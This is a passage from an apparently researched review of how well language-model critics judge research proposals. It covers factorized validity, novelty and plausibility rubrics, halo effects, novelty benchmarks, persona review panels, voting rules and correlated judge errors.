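According to the paper's abstract, such prompts raised success from 42% to 56% on average, but these figures match only the six set-ups with reasoning. Without reasoning, Think-in-Opposites helped a little, while Dual-Goal lowered success, for example from 33% to 10% for Qwen3-32B. Among the set-ups with reasoning, the strongest model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained least, rising from 73% to 78% with either prompt, so newer models may have less to gain.

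Testing against a guess is also only part of the skill. Under the ordinary prompt, the set-ups without reasoning made a higher proportion of contradicting tests than those with it, but won less than half as often. In a shorter, easier version of the game, the researchers gave the three Qwen3 models a list of possible rules. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio of contradicting to fitting tests in the two larger models, but raised their success rate by at most two percentage points. Those two models already won more than three-quarters of these games with the ordinary prompt, so thinking of the right rule may be much of the difficulty in the main game. The equivalent for a research critic would be thinking of the missing condition.

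A test that fits the guess can also refute it. If the guess is "all even" and the real rule is "even and increasing", then 6, 4, 2 fits the guess but gets a "no". Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their measure, but argue that most of their hidden rules are broad enough to make tests that contradict the guess more useful. The table of conditions needs tests that could show a condition to be false, so the prompt asks what result would do that.

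Think-in-Opposites also helped reasoning models in a second game, where they had to work out which objects switched on a machine. Their success rate rose by about nine percentage points, but the rate for non-reasoning models didn't change. Both games have a hidden answer and give instant, reliable feedback, which a research proposal does not. Jhaveri and colleagues leave scientific discovery to future work.

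### Evidence on research ideas

A search found no trials of AI critics that list the conditions a research idea's conclusion depends on and check each one. The closest systems do only part of this. ScholarEval checks an idea's methods against earlier papers, but doesn't check those conditions. The system in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* recovers an argument's premises, including unstated ones, but its arguments come from debates.

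The evidence from business is indirect too. Ehrig and Schmidt prove results about what a consistent strategist should believe, but don't test whether people who follow their framework make better decisions. They cite a randomised trial by Camuffo and colleagues (2020) in which entrepreneurs who developed hypotheses and tested them systematically made better decisions than those who didn't. That trial supports testing assumptions in general, but doesn't show how often a list of conditions would lead an AI critic to reject a sound proposal or approve an unsound one.

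## Scoring validity, novelty and plausibility separately

A table of conditions helps an author repair a plan, but a funder comparing a hundred proposals usually wants scores. A single overall score is hard to interpret, because a 4 out of 10 could mean that the test is badly designed, the idea is old or the claim seems unlikely. A factorized rubric has separate scores for validity, novelty and plausibility.

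Each quality can also have its own anchors, which describe what the points on its scale mean. It can be scored in its own call, a fresh request to the model that contains no other question. The prompt can include instructions on what to ignore, such as "do not consider novelty".

### A rubric for the reversed-sentence proposal

The table shows a rubric of this kind. Its last two rows give the scores a careful critic might award two versions of the reversed-sentence plan: the original, which gives one model twice as much training text, and a version with the same amount of text for each model.

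| | Internal validity | Novelty | Prior plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | If the stated premises hold and the tests come out as hoped, would the conclusion follow? | Does the proposal add anything that earlier work lacks? | Going only by what researchers already know, how likely is the claim to be true? |
| Leave out | Whether the claim is new or likely | Whether the claim is likely or the test is good | Whether the claim is new or the test is good |
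| Low end | 1: the hoped-for result would be almost as likely if the claim were false | 1: earlier work contains every part | 0%: certainly false |
| Middle | 3: the result would favour the claim, but a serious rival explanation would remain | 3: known parts in a new combination or setting | 50%: as likely true as false |
| High end | 5: no serious rival explanation would remain | 5: no earlier work contains the central idea | 100%: certainly true |
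| Plan as written | 1 | 3 | 10% |
| Plan with equal text | 3 | 3 | 10% |

Plausibility is a percentage so that readers can use it directly in Bayes' rule and aren't tempted to average it with a score out of five. Equal text raises validity only to 3, because chance differences between training runs could still explain a higher score, and a total score doesn't show how far ahead a model plans. Novelty and plausibility stay the same because the repair changes neither the claim nor the earlier literature.

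The prompt for the validity call could read:

> Read the research proposal below and answer one question. If its stated premises hold and its tests come out as hoped, would its conclusion follow?
>
> Do not consider whether the claim is new, important or likely to be true. Separate reviews cover those.
>
> List every other explanation for the hoped-for result that the plan leaves open, and quote the part of the plan that leaves each one open. Then choose a score from 1 to 5 using the descriptions below.

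Separate calls stop one score from influencing another, but the critic still reads the claim in every call. The ten open models in the syllogism study by Bertolazzi and colleagues judged only validity, yet they rejected valid arguments more often when the conclusions were implausible. An experimenter can check a rubric for this bias by replacing the claim with a more likely one and keeping the plan, including its unequal text. The validity score should stay at 1.

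### The halo effect

Raters often let their general impression of something affect their scores for its separate qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces research on this effect in human raters back to 1920 and cites it as a reason to have LLM judges take one criterion at a time. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found something like it in language models, which tended to give similar scores across dimensions even when some were objectively weaker.

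Correlated subscores are the usual sign of a halo. Suppose a critic scores 200 proposals, and its validity and novelty scores correlate at 0.8, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. A halo could explain this, but careful researchers may also have more original ideas. To help separate the two explanations, two groups of experts could score the same proposals, one group for validity only and the other for novelty only. If their scores correlated at 0.3, much of the critic's 0.8 would probably be halo, although random error in the experts' scores would also lower their correlation.

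Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used a statistical model to separate halo from real differences in quality in 12 LLM judges' scores of student essays. The model predicted each subscore from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the dimension. Without a halo, the prediction errors should be unrelated across dimensions, so a judge has a halo if its errors tend to be high together or low together. In an exploratory test, scoring each dimension in a separate call halved the halo. The judges' halo at first appeared at least as strong as that of trained human raters, but there was no credible excess when humans and models were put on the same scoring scheme. These results come from student essays and may not carry over to research proposals.

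Putting several questions in one call also makes the answers depend on each other in less predictable ways. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares models' verdicts on each criterion alone with their verdicts when they see all the criteria together. On a set of medical conversations, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 89% of individual criteria, but all its verdicts matched for only 36% of conversations. Random variation can't explain this, because every model's results matched at least 98% of the time when it repeated an evaluation. On answers to scientific questions, which the models scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's scores matched 72% of the time. These figures show that seeing the other criteria changes some verdicts, but not that separate verdicts are more often right.

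A rubric can also narrow what the critic looks for. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, warns that telling judges what to look at also permits them to ignore everything else. The validity prompt above therefore asks for every other explanation instead of listing flaws to check, because a list can leave out the flaw that matters, just as a table of conditions can leave out the condition that matters.

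### Averages and minimum bars

Averaging separate scores removes much of their value. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol score research ideas from 1 to 10 on validity, feasibility, significance and clarity, then used the mean as a measure of quality. They scored novelty separately, and used the mean to compare ways of choosing background literature, not to approve ideas.

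Such a mean would be risky as a filter. A proposal with 2 for validity and 9 for everything else averages 7.25, which is higher than a proposal with 7 for everything. Doubling the weight on validity lowers the first proposal to 6.2 and puts the two in the right order, but the first would still pass if the threshold were 6. A rule that fails any proposal with less than 5 for validity would reject it, however high its marks for clarity and significance.

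A novel claim adds little to a study that can't validly test it. Averaging validity and novelty scores ignores this dependence because it assumes that each quality adds value regardless of the other. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes the general problem that a weighted sum gives false credit when one criterion is a prerequisite for another.

A minimum bar relies heavily on one score, though, and the meaning of that score depends on which judge gives it. Sunkavalli's 12 judges correlated about equally well with human markers (0.47 to 0.56), but their average severity differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Switching to another version of a model shifted the scores by up to 133 points. A bar that suits one critic may therefore reject far too many sound proposals after an upgrade. Whoever runs the critic can catch this by rescoring a fixed set of proposals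 of known quality after every change.

Only validity should have a minimum threshold, with novelty and plausibility reported beside it for the reader to weigh. Setting a threshold for every quality would bring back the problem of long lists, since each extra threshold gives a sound proposal another chance to fail. Requiring a minimum plausibility also makes no sense if the aim is to give unlikely ideas a fair test.

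### Novelty scores on 1,381 ideas

A score is useful only if it measures the quality it is named after, and novelty scores often don't. In March 2026, Schopf and Färber released RINoBench (*Is this Idea Novel?*), a set of 1,381 research ideas condensed from ICLR submissions of 2022 and 2023. They kept papers whose reviewers gave similar novelty ratings and converted the average ratings to a five-point scale. A 1 means that all aspects of the idea exist in prior work, a 3 that it may combine known approaches in new ways, and a 5 that it is highly innovative.

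Seven models scored the 277 test ideas. For each idea, they received the scale, the idea, and the titles and abstracts of an average of about 25 related papers. The table gives their F1 scores (out of 100) for each point on the scale. The last row, calculated from the number of ideas at each point, shows what a critic would get by always answering "3".

| Model | 1 (15 ideas) | 2 (60) | 3 (87) | 4 (81) | 5 (34) | Mean F1 | Average error, in points |
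|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.2 | 41.3 | 5.4 | 14.6 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 45.0 | 0.0 | 9.5 | 1.04 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.1 | 42.7 | 5.1 | 13.0 | 1.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0 | 3.0 | 30.1 | 40.7 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.1 | 45.6 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 0.99 |
| o3 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 35.6 | 39.7 | 0.0 | 16.2 | 0.93 |
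| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 32.2 | 37.3 | 0.0 | 17.2 | 0.93 |
| Always "3" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 0.86 |

No model gave a 1 to any of the 15 ideas that should have received one. We can't tell from an F1 of zero whether a model ever gave a 1 to some other idea. Most answers were 3 or 4, so the models scored the least novel ideas too high and the most novel ones too low. Schopf and Färber describe the average errors of about one point as relatively low, but always answering "3" would produce a lower average error.

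The models' written reasons were much better than their scores. By the researchers' measure, GPT-5's justifications covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new, and less than 1% of its claims lacked support. Similarly, in SoundnessBench, GPT-5.4 pointed out that a plan lacked an important metric but still rated the plan "high".

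Some of the disagreement may come from the labels. ICLR's reviewers rated "technical novelty and significance" and "empirical novelty and significance", so their scores mix novelty with importance, which a factorized rubric is meant to keep separate. As in SoundnessBench, the reviewers had also seen each paper's results. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier.

### A change of wording that reverses the verdict

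Newer models have a different problem, which doesn't depend on the labels. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (October 2026), Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same ideas with different prompts. They collected 154 ICLR 2026 papers whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed, and 145 whose originality most had disputed and none had praised. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 154 ideas in a single pass, and assumed that these were less novel than the praised papers. A computer science professor compared 30 pairs of human and generated ideas without knowing the source of each, and preferred the human idea every time.

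The main prompt tells the judge to "focus only on the novelty" and ignore feasibility and clarity. It also warns against giving credit for merely combining common methods. When the models judged one human-written idea at a time, removing this warning raised GPT-5.4's F1 from 66.6 to 76.6 but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's from 80.5 to 73.9.

The changes were larger when the judges had to pick the more novel of two ideas. One prompt included a statement that reviewers at a top conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and the judges had to identify which was which. Another left out the reviewers and included only the question of which idea was novel. On pairs with a generated idea, this omission lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points (counting ties as errors) and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. Two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, so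 this instability would remain even if some labels were wrong.

Looking up earlier papers helped only some of the judges and sometimes misled them. One judge had agreed with the reviewers that an idea combining two concepts was novel. After seeing one paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients. A judge could dismiss the reversed-sentence proposal the same way if a search turned up one paper on reordered text and another on planning benchmarks. On the set with generated ideas, a judge built on GPT-5.6 Sol with unlimited searches reached an F1 of 78. It scored 11 points lower than Opus 4.6 with a handful of abstracts and cost ten times as much.

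Sternlicht and colleagues' results show that a judge can stick to a narrow question and still answer it unreliably. One novelty score from one prompt is weak grounds for rejecting a proposal, and averaging it with other scores would make the overall score unstable too. They did not test removing only the "focus only on the novelty" instruction, so their results don't show how well it works.

### What 6,749 scientists' ratings showed

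Scientists seem able to separate at least some of these qualities. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, invited the writers of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the background of the scientists' own papers. Each scientist received five hypotheses and was asked to rate their novelty, their feasibility, their probability of being true, and how willing the scientist would be to adopt them. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

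Scientists' willingness to adopt a hypothesis depended most on how likely they thought it was to be true. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point more likely to be true than their average, with other ratings unchanged, their willingness to adopt it rose by 0.31 points. An extra point of feasibility added 0.13 and one of novelty 0.12. Scientists in biology and medicine gave probability more weight than social scientists did. Bao and colleagues suggest this is because failed experiments in the life sciences are expensive. An overall score would hide such differences in preference, while separate scores let each funder apply their own weights.

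The ratings also moved in opposite directions as the generated hypotheses became more similar to the author's own. For each 0.1 increase in similarity, on a scale where identical texts score 1, authors rated the hypothesis 0.34 points more probable and 0.23 points more feasible, but 0.32 points less novel. These changes nearly cancel in an equal average of the three ratings, which rises by less than 0.1 points. Even after accounting for the three ratings, authors' willingness to adopt a hypothesis rose by about 0.13 points for each 0.1 increase in similarity.

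Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to adopt the hypotheses, but did not rate their quality significantly lower. If the survey had asked only "would you pursue this?", the answers would have mixed the quality of the ideas with the habits of the person judging them.

Bao and colleagues also conclude that novelty, feasibility and probability are separable because a single model could learn to predict all three without losing accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the opposite effects of similarity, since the model could also have done so if the three ratings were almost the same.

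Language models matched the scientists' ratings poorly. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research the same questions and scales, and no correlation with the scientists' ratings was above 0.35. The models matched the probability ratings best. As in RINoBench, their scores clustered, this time in the upper middle of a nine-point scale, and encouraging them to use the extremes made little difference. When the researchers asked which of two hypotheses the scientist had rated higher, the models were right between 53% and 61% of the time.

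The survey had no question about soundness, and the scientists rated hypotheses, not plans for testing them. Their answers show that people can separate novelty from plausibility, but not that they can separate either from validity. In *Publication Prejudices*, journal reviewers rated identical methods lower when the results contradicted their views, which suggests that separating validity from the other two is harder.

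### Do unusual ideas get lower soundness scores?

The studies cited here leave open whether language models give unusual ideas lower soundness scores just for being unusual. A direct test would compare the soundness scores of unusual and conventional proposals whose tests are equally good. SoundnessBench has soundness labels but doesn't match its proposals in this way. RINoBench and the study by Sternlicht and colleagues cover only novelty, and the survey covers everything except soundness. None of them examines work that reviewers first rejected and later research vindicated.

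The indirect evidence is mixed. The syllogism results suggest that language models would penalise unusual ideas, but a study described below found that a judge can also overrate ideas that sound original. The same model could do both. An idea might then gain a point for novelty and lose one for soundness, and the two errors would cancel out in its overall score.

The most direct experiment would vary soundness and plausibility independently, as the syllogism studies did, by attaching both conventional and unusual claims to the same sound and flawed test plans. If unusual claims lowered the scores of only the sound plans, the critic would be wrongly dismissing sound plans because their claims seemed implausible. If they lowered the scores of the flawed plans by as much, the critic would simply be stricter with unusual claims.

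A retrospective test on papers that were later vindicated would be closer to real research, but harder to interpret. Later literature in a model's training data would reveal which claims turned out to be true, so the test would need papers vindicated only after that data ended. It would also need rejected papers that were never vindicated, or a critic could do well by approving everything. Later success wouldn't prove that the original paper was sound.

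### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Even a reliable score may be a poor predictor of how a project will turn out. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested this with ideas from a 2024 experiment, in which human experts had rated ideas from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from other experts. Many people took that result as a sign that language models were already good at coming up with research ideas, although nobody had yet carried the ideas out.

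In the follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out one idea, assigned at random within a topic they had chosen. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from the model. The researchers spent 103 hours each on average and could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets, but not the core method. They then wrote short papers, which 58 experts reviewed and scored from 1 to 10 without knowing where the ideas had come from.

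| Score | Human ideas: before → after | Change | Model's ideas: before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

Ratings of the model's ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ideas on all four scores. The model's ideas were rated higher on every score before the projects and lower afterward, although with only 43 projects the final differences could be due to chance. For most scores, ratings before a project correlated only weakly with ratings after it. For excitement about the model's ideas, the correlation was moderately negative.

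The effectiveness score should change, because reviewers had to guess at effectiveness before the experiments were run and could see it afterwards. The fall in the novelty score is more surprising, since running an experiment doesn't change what earlier papers contain. Reviewers may have understood the ideas better once they could read a full paper. There may also have been a halo effect, in which disappointing results lowered a score that should not depend on them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

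Reviewers scored soundness only after the projects were finished, giving the human ideas 5.38 on average and the model's 4.73. So the study doesn't show whether a soundness score at the proposal stage would have predicted the outcome better than novelty or excitement did. All the scores also came from people, so the results are a warning about judging untested ideas in general, but they don't measure how well AI critics do it.

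### Comparing a judge's scores with later papers

Carrying out ideas takes months, so *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) instead checked whether ideas resembled papers that researchers went on to publish. Llama-3.3-70B generated 200 ideas on ten AI topics, half with access to papers from before June 2023 and half with only the name of the topic. A program compared each idea with 27,589 papers from June 2023 to December 2025. Each paper had an impact score, weighted 60% on citations and 40% on whether it had appeared at a leading conference. An idea received the score of the highest-scoring paper that closely matched it, or zero if none did.

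Qwen3-32B also judged the ideas and gave the two groups almost the same overall scores, 7.44 with literature and 7.40 without, while their average impact scores were 0.297 and 0.119. The overall scores hid differences on individual criteria. Qwen3-32B rated the ideas written without literature 0.42 points higher for novelty and 0.30 higher for expected impact, but 0.59 lower for feasibility.

The correlations between the judge's scores and the impact scores were:

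| Judge's score | Ideas written with literature | Ideas written without |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.291 (p = 0.003) | −0.140 (p = 0.164) |
| Feasibility | +0.252 (p = 0.012) | +0.006 (p = 0.951) |
| Expected impact | −0.225 (p = 0.025) | −0.150 (p = 0.135) |
| Overall | −0.075 (p = 0.457) | −0.124 (p = 0.219) |

Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that sound novel. Some examples fit this conclusion. The judge gave 8 out of 10 to a broad proposal for a game-theoretic framework that matched no later paper, and a lower score to a specific plan for making image generators more efficient, which did match a later paper. But the negative correlation with novelty is statistically significant only for the ideas written with literature, and it has other possible explanations.

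The impact score works against novelty. An idea that nobody else pursued gets zero, however good it is, and the least conventional ideas are the most likely to go unpursued. Jiang acknowledges this conformity bias and accepts it as a trade-off. The judge, Qwen3-32B, came out in 2025, so it had probably seen many of the later papers in training. It may have rated an idea that closely matched one of them as less novel because the idea was no longer as new by then.

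The model that generated the ideas had a similar advantage. Its training data ran to December 2023, six months into the period treated as the future. Jiang calls these six months a safety margin, but they meant that the training data included some of the papers the ideas were supposed to anticipate. Both groups of ideas came from the same model, so this probably doesn't explain the gap between them. A cleaner version would count only papers published after both models' training data ended.

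Citations are also a poor test of soundness. A badly controlled experiment with an exciting result may attract more citations than a well-designed one that refutes a popular hypothesis. To test whether validity scores are predictive, researchers would have to score plans before the experiments are run, then check whether the results of the highly rated ones replicated more often.

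## Panels of AI reviewers with different personas

The methods described so far rely on a single critic. Conferences usually ask several people to review each paper, since one reviewer may notice a flaw that another misses. An AI panel imitates this by having several critics judge the same work. The easiest way to set one up is to run the same model several times with different personas, which are short descriptions of a reviewer's attitude or priorities, such as "a sceptic who looks for flaws" or "an expert in experimental design".

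A panel usually works in three stages:

1. Each reviewer reads the proposal and writes a review without seeing the others.
2. In some systems, the reviewers then read one another's reviews and may revise their own.
3. A further model, acting as metareviewer or area chair, reads all the reviews and writes a summary and a verdict. Some systems count the reviewers' votes instead.

Suppose a panel reviews the reversed-sentence plan, which gives one model twice as much training text as the other. A persona concerned with experiments should object to the unequal text. A persona concerned with theory may ask whether the benchmark measures planning, and one concerned with practical uses may approve the plan. The unequal text is reason enough to reject the plan as written, so the outcome depends on how the last stage handles an objection that only one reviewer raised.

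### ReviewerToo's thirteen personas

Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest test of personas in *ReviewerToo*, giving 13 of them to a single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Three personas differ in attitude. The critical one looks for flaws, the permissive one assumes good faith, and the neutral default follows the conference's guidelines. Others differ in what they value, such as the empiricist (data, baselines and statistics), the theorist (coherent ideas) and the pedagogical reviewer (clear explanation). The rest are stylised characters, including a visionary who looks for bold shifts in thinking and a probabilistic reviewer who cares about how uncertainty is handled.

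A search agent first summarises related papers. Each reviewer must support its judgments with passages from the submission or from that summary, then recommend accepting or rejecting the paper. A model playing the author can write a rebuttal. Finally, a metareviewer checks the reviewers' factual claims, discards unsupported ones and gives a verdict.

Sahu and colleagues compared the verdicts with ICLR's decisions on 1,963 submissions to its 2025 conference. ICLR had accepted 45% of them. Its decisions also reflect novelty and importance, so a verdict that differs from ICLR's decision is not always wrong about soundness.

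| Reviewer | Accepted papers it rejected | Rejected papers it accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 53.6% | – | – |
| Permissive | nearly 0% | nearly 100% | 46.8% | – | – |
| Default (neutral) | 16% | 41% | 70.6% | 1.2 | +0.4 |
| Theorist | 24% | 32% | 71.9% | 1.2 | +0.1 |
| Pedagogical | 51% | 11% | 70.3% | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Empiricist | 55% | 13% | 67.6% | 1.0 | −0.6 |
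| Majority vote of all 13 | about 25% | about 25% | 75.1% | 1.4 | 0.0 |

The table's error rates for the theorist, pedagogical reviewer and empiricist come from columns that the paper labels as false positives and false negatives. The values in those columns are consistent with the paper's other results only if they are the shares of correct verdicts, so the table treats them that way. The other error rates are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

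The critical and permissive personas each gave nearly every paper the same verdict, much as GPT-5.4 did under SoundnessBench's strict prompt, so their verdicts are of little use for telling which papers are better. The other four personas in the table differ mainly in their acceptance thresholds. The neutral reviewer told accepted papers from rejected ones about as well as the theorist and the pedagogical reviewer did, and slightly better than the empiricist.

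Other parts of the prompt also moved the threshold. Without the conference's guidelines and the literature summary, the pedagogical persona rejected only 30% of accepted papers and accepted 20% of rejected ones, for a d′ of 1.4, the same as the majority vote of all 13 personas. Nobody could have known in advance that this set-up would do so well, but the result shows that the vote gained little over a good single reviewer.

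The metareviewer seems to have gained more. After reading all the reviews, it matched the conference's decision on 81.8% of papers, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. The human reviewers had an advantage because the conference based its decisions partly on their reviews.

The metareviewer's results are hard to compare directly with the majority vote's, because its precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with one another only if about a third of its papers had been accepted, whereas the personas' figures imply just under half. The metareviewer may have judged a different set of papers, or one of the figures may be wrong. Balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on the share of accepted papers, was 80.1% for the metareviewer and 75.2% for the vote.

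Some of that gain may come from checking the reviewers' claims rather than from the personas. To find out what the personas contributed, Sahu and colleagues would have needed to give the metareviewer 13 reviews by the neutral persona as well. The summary step was also fragile. Adding a baseline reviewer to the three best personas lowered the metareviewer's accuracy from 74.8% to 61.2%.

### Letting the reviewers discuss

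Discussion lets reviewers withdraw mistaken objections, but it may also persuade them to drop correct ones. In *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a panel with discussion, using Gemini 2.5 Flash for every role. Their six personas were an expert, a critic, an optimist, a consensus-seeking harmonizer, a bluffer who reads only part of the paper but sounds confident, and a skimmer who makes little effort.

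Three randomly chosen personas reviewed each paper, read one another's reviews and revised their own. An area chair then decided whether to accept the paper and ranked the three reviewers. The top-ranked reviewer gained 100 points and the bottom-ranked one lost 100, in a simplified version of Elo, the chess rating system.

The simulation ran for 30 rounds, with two papers in each round. The published rates correspond exactly to 22 papers that ICLR had accepted and 38 that it had not.

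| Who could see the ratings | Accepted papers rejected (of 22) | Other papers accepted (of 38) | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 22 | 55% | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Area chair | 3 | 17 | 67% | 1.2 | +0.5 |
| Area chair and reviewers | 8 | 10 | 70% | 1.0 | −0.1 |

When the area chair could see the ratings, both kinds of error fell, perhaps because it gave less weight to the skimmer. Accuracy was highest when the reviewers could see the ratings too, but the panel then accepted fewer bad papers and rejected more good ones, so it had become stricter rather than better at telling good papers from bad. Huang and colleagues report that these reviewers changed their tone, selectivity and confidence more than the substance of their reviews.

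These results are only suggestive. The first two rows differ by seven correct verdicts, which could be chance. The ratings measure what the area chair liked, not whether a reviewer was right. Every version included discussion, so the study can't show whether discussion helped.

In *Discuss More, Comment Less*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested their panel with and without discussion. Their system, RoundtableReview, gives one model, GLM-5.2, three academic roles and three industry roles. Each role searches a different source, such as survey papers, patents or code repositories, and writes up to three comments.

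In the discussion, each reviewer marks each of the other reviewers' comments as "agreement", "needs improvement" or "disagreement". A reviewer may agree with at most five comments and must disagree with at least three. The panel drops a comment if three of the other five reviewers oppose it. Reviewers can then keep, revise or withdraw their remaining comments before the panel votes on each one. Some roles' votes count for more. A chair turns the surviving comments into a short list of suggestions.

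To test the system, Zhou and colleagues had two AI writing systems, ARIS and PaperOrchestra, each write 40 papers and revise them using the panel's suggestions. Three LLM judges compared each revised paper with its original. The table shows how often they preferred the revision, averaged over the judges.

| Writing system and quality judged | Panel with discussion | Panel without discussion |
|---|---|---|
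| ARIS, whole paper | 95.8% | 92.5% |
| PaperOrchestra, whole paper | 88.3% | 83.3% |
| ARIS, literature review | 42.5% | 56.7% |
| PaperOrchestra, literature review | 44.2% | 30.0% |

Discussion improved the overall result slightly, by one or two papers in 40. For literature reviews, it helped one writing system and hurt the other. The short list of comments mentioned in the paper's title comes mostly from the chair's instructions, which limit the list with or without discussion. The panel made about 4.3 comments per paper with discussion and 4.4 without, while ordinary single-model reviewers made between 13 and 18.

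A better revision doesn't show that a panel would make better decisions about which papers to accept. RoundtableReview's rules could remove the most important objection. If only the technical expert notices the unequal text in the reversed-sentence plan and three other roles think it is unimportant, the comment is dropped before the vote.

### The voting rule decides which error dominates

The effect of a voting rule is easy to calculate if reviewers make independent errors. Suppose five personas each reject 10% of sound ideas and 60% of unsound ones. Each persona then has a d′ of 1.5 and a c of +0.5. The table shows how the panel performs when a given number of objections (votes to reject) is enough to reject an idea.

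| Objections needed to reject | Sound ideas rejected | Unsound ideas rejected | Unsound ideas approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 99% | 1% | 2.5 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 8% | 91% | 9% | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| 3 (majority) | 0.9% | 68% | 32% | 2.9 | +1.0 |
| 4 | 0.05% | 34% | 66% | 2.9 | +1.9 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 8% | 92% | 2.8 | +2.8 |

Suppose each of five personas independently approves 90% of sound ideas and 40% of unsound ones. If one objection is enough to reject an idea, the panel rejects 41% of sound ideas (1 − 0.9⁵) and approves only 1% of unsound ones (0.4⁵).

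The panel discriminates much better than any of its members under every voting rule. Changing the rule barely affects discrimination (d′) but shifts the threshold for dismissal a lot. Nearly all the errors are false dismissals when one objection is enough for dismissal, and nearly all are false acceptances when a majority must object. Majority voting is more common, but requiring two objections makes the two kinds of error about equally frequent.

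The voting rule matters even more when personas have extreme thresholds. A panel with ReviewerToo's critical persona would reject almost everything if one objection were enough to reject a paper, and a panel with its permissive persona would accept almost everything if one approval were enough to accept it. Under majority voting, the two personas' votes usually cancel out, so neither contributes much.

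A metareviewer has no fixed rule, but its instructions can have a similar effect. When instructed to look for consensus, it may treat a lone objection as an outlier. One mistaken reviewer can also cause it to reject a sound idea if its instructions are to reject any plan with a serious flaw.

### When the reviewers share their mistakes

Five personas run on one model are unlikely to make independent errors, because they share its knowledge and blind spots. Suppose that all five give the same verdict for the same reason on 40% of ideas, and that they judge the rest independently. Each persona still rejects 10% of sound ideas and 60% of unsound ones, but the errors of any two now have a correlation of 0.4.

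If one objection is enough to reject an idea, the panel now rejects 29% of sound ideas and 83% of unsound ones. Its d′ is 1.5, no better than that of a single persona. If a majority must object, it rejects 4.5% of sound ideas and 65% of unsound ones, for a d′ of 2.1. This improves on a single persona, but by much less than the independent panel did.

A standard formula from survey statistics expresses this loss as an effective number of judges:

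n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the mean correlation between the errors of each pair. Averaging n independent judges divides the random variation in their error rate by n. Correlation makes the remaining variation 1 + (n − 1)r times as large, so the panel's average is only as steady as that of n_eff independent judges. n_eff equals n when r is 0 and falls to 1 when r is 1. With r at 0.4, n_eff for the five personas above is 5 / 2.6, or about 1.9. Adding judges at the same r can't raise n_eff above 1/r, which is 2.5 here.

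*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors are correlated across nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates.

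*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested a panel of ten judges, made up of five small open models with two prompts each, on picking the better of two responses. The judges had a correlation of 0.206, which made the panel equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges.

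The effective number depends on how much judges repeat one another's mistakes, not on how many they make, so a panel with a higher number can still give worse verdicts. On the 400 pairs of responses that both panels judged, the majority of the three strong models was right 93% of the time. The majority of the ten weaker judges, which were equivalent to 3.75 independent judges on those pairs, was right 60% of the time, counting ties as errors.

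The average correlation can also hide a group of judges who make similar errors. Hossain and colleagues sorted judges into such groups, then looked at 319 cases where the majority was wrong. In 104 of them, removing one group corrected the verdict. They don't report how many correct verdicts the same removals would have made wrong.

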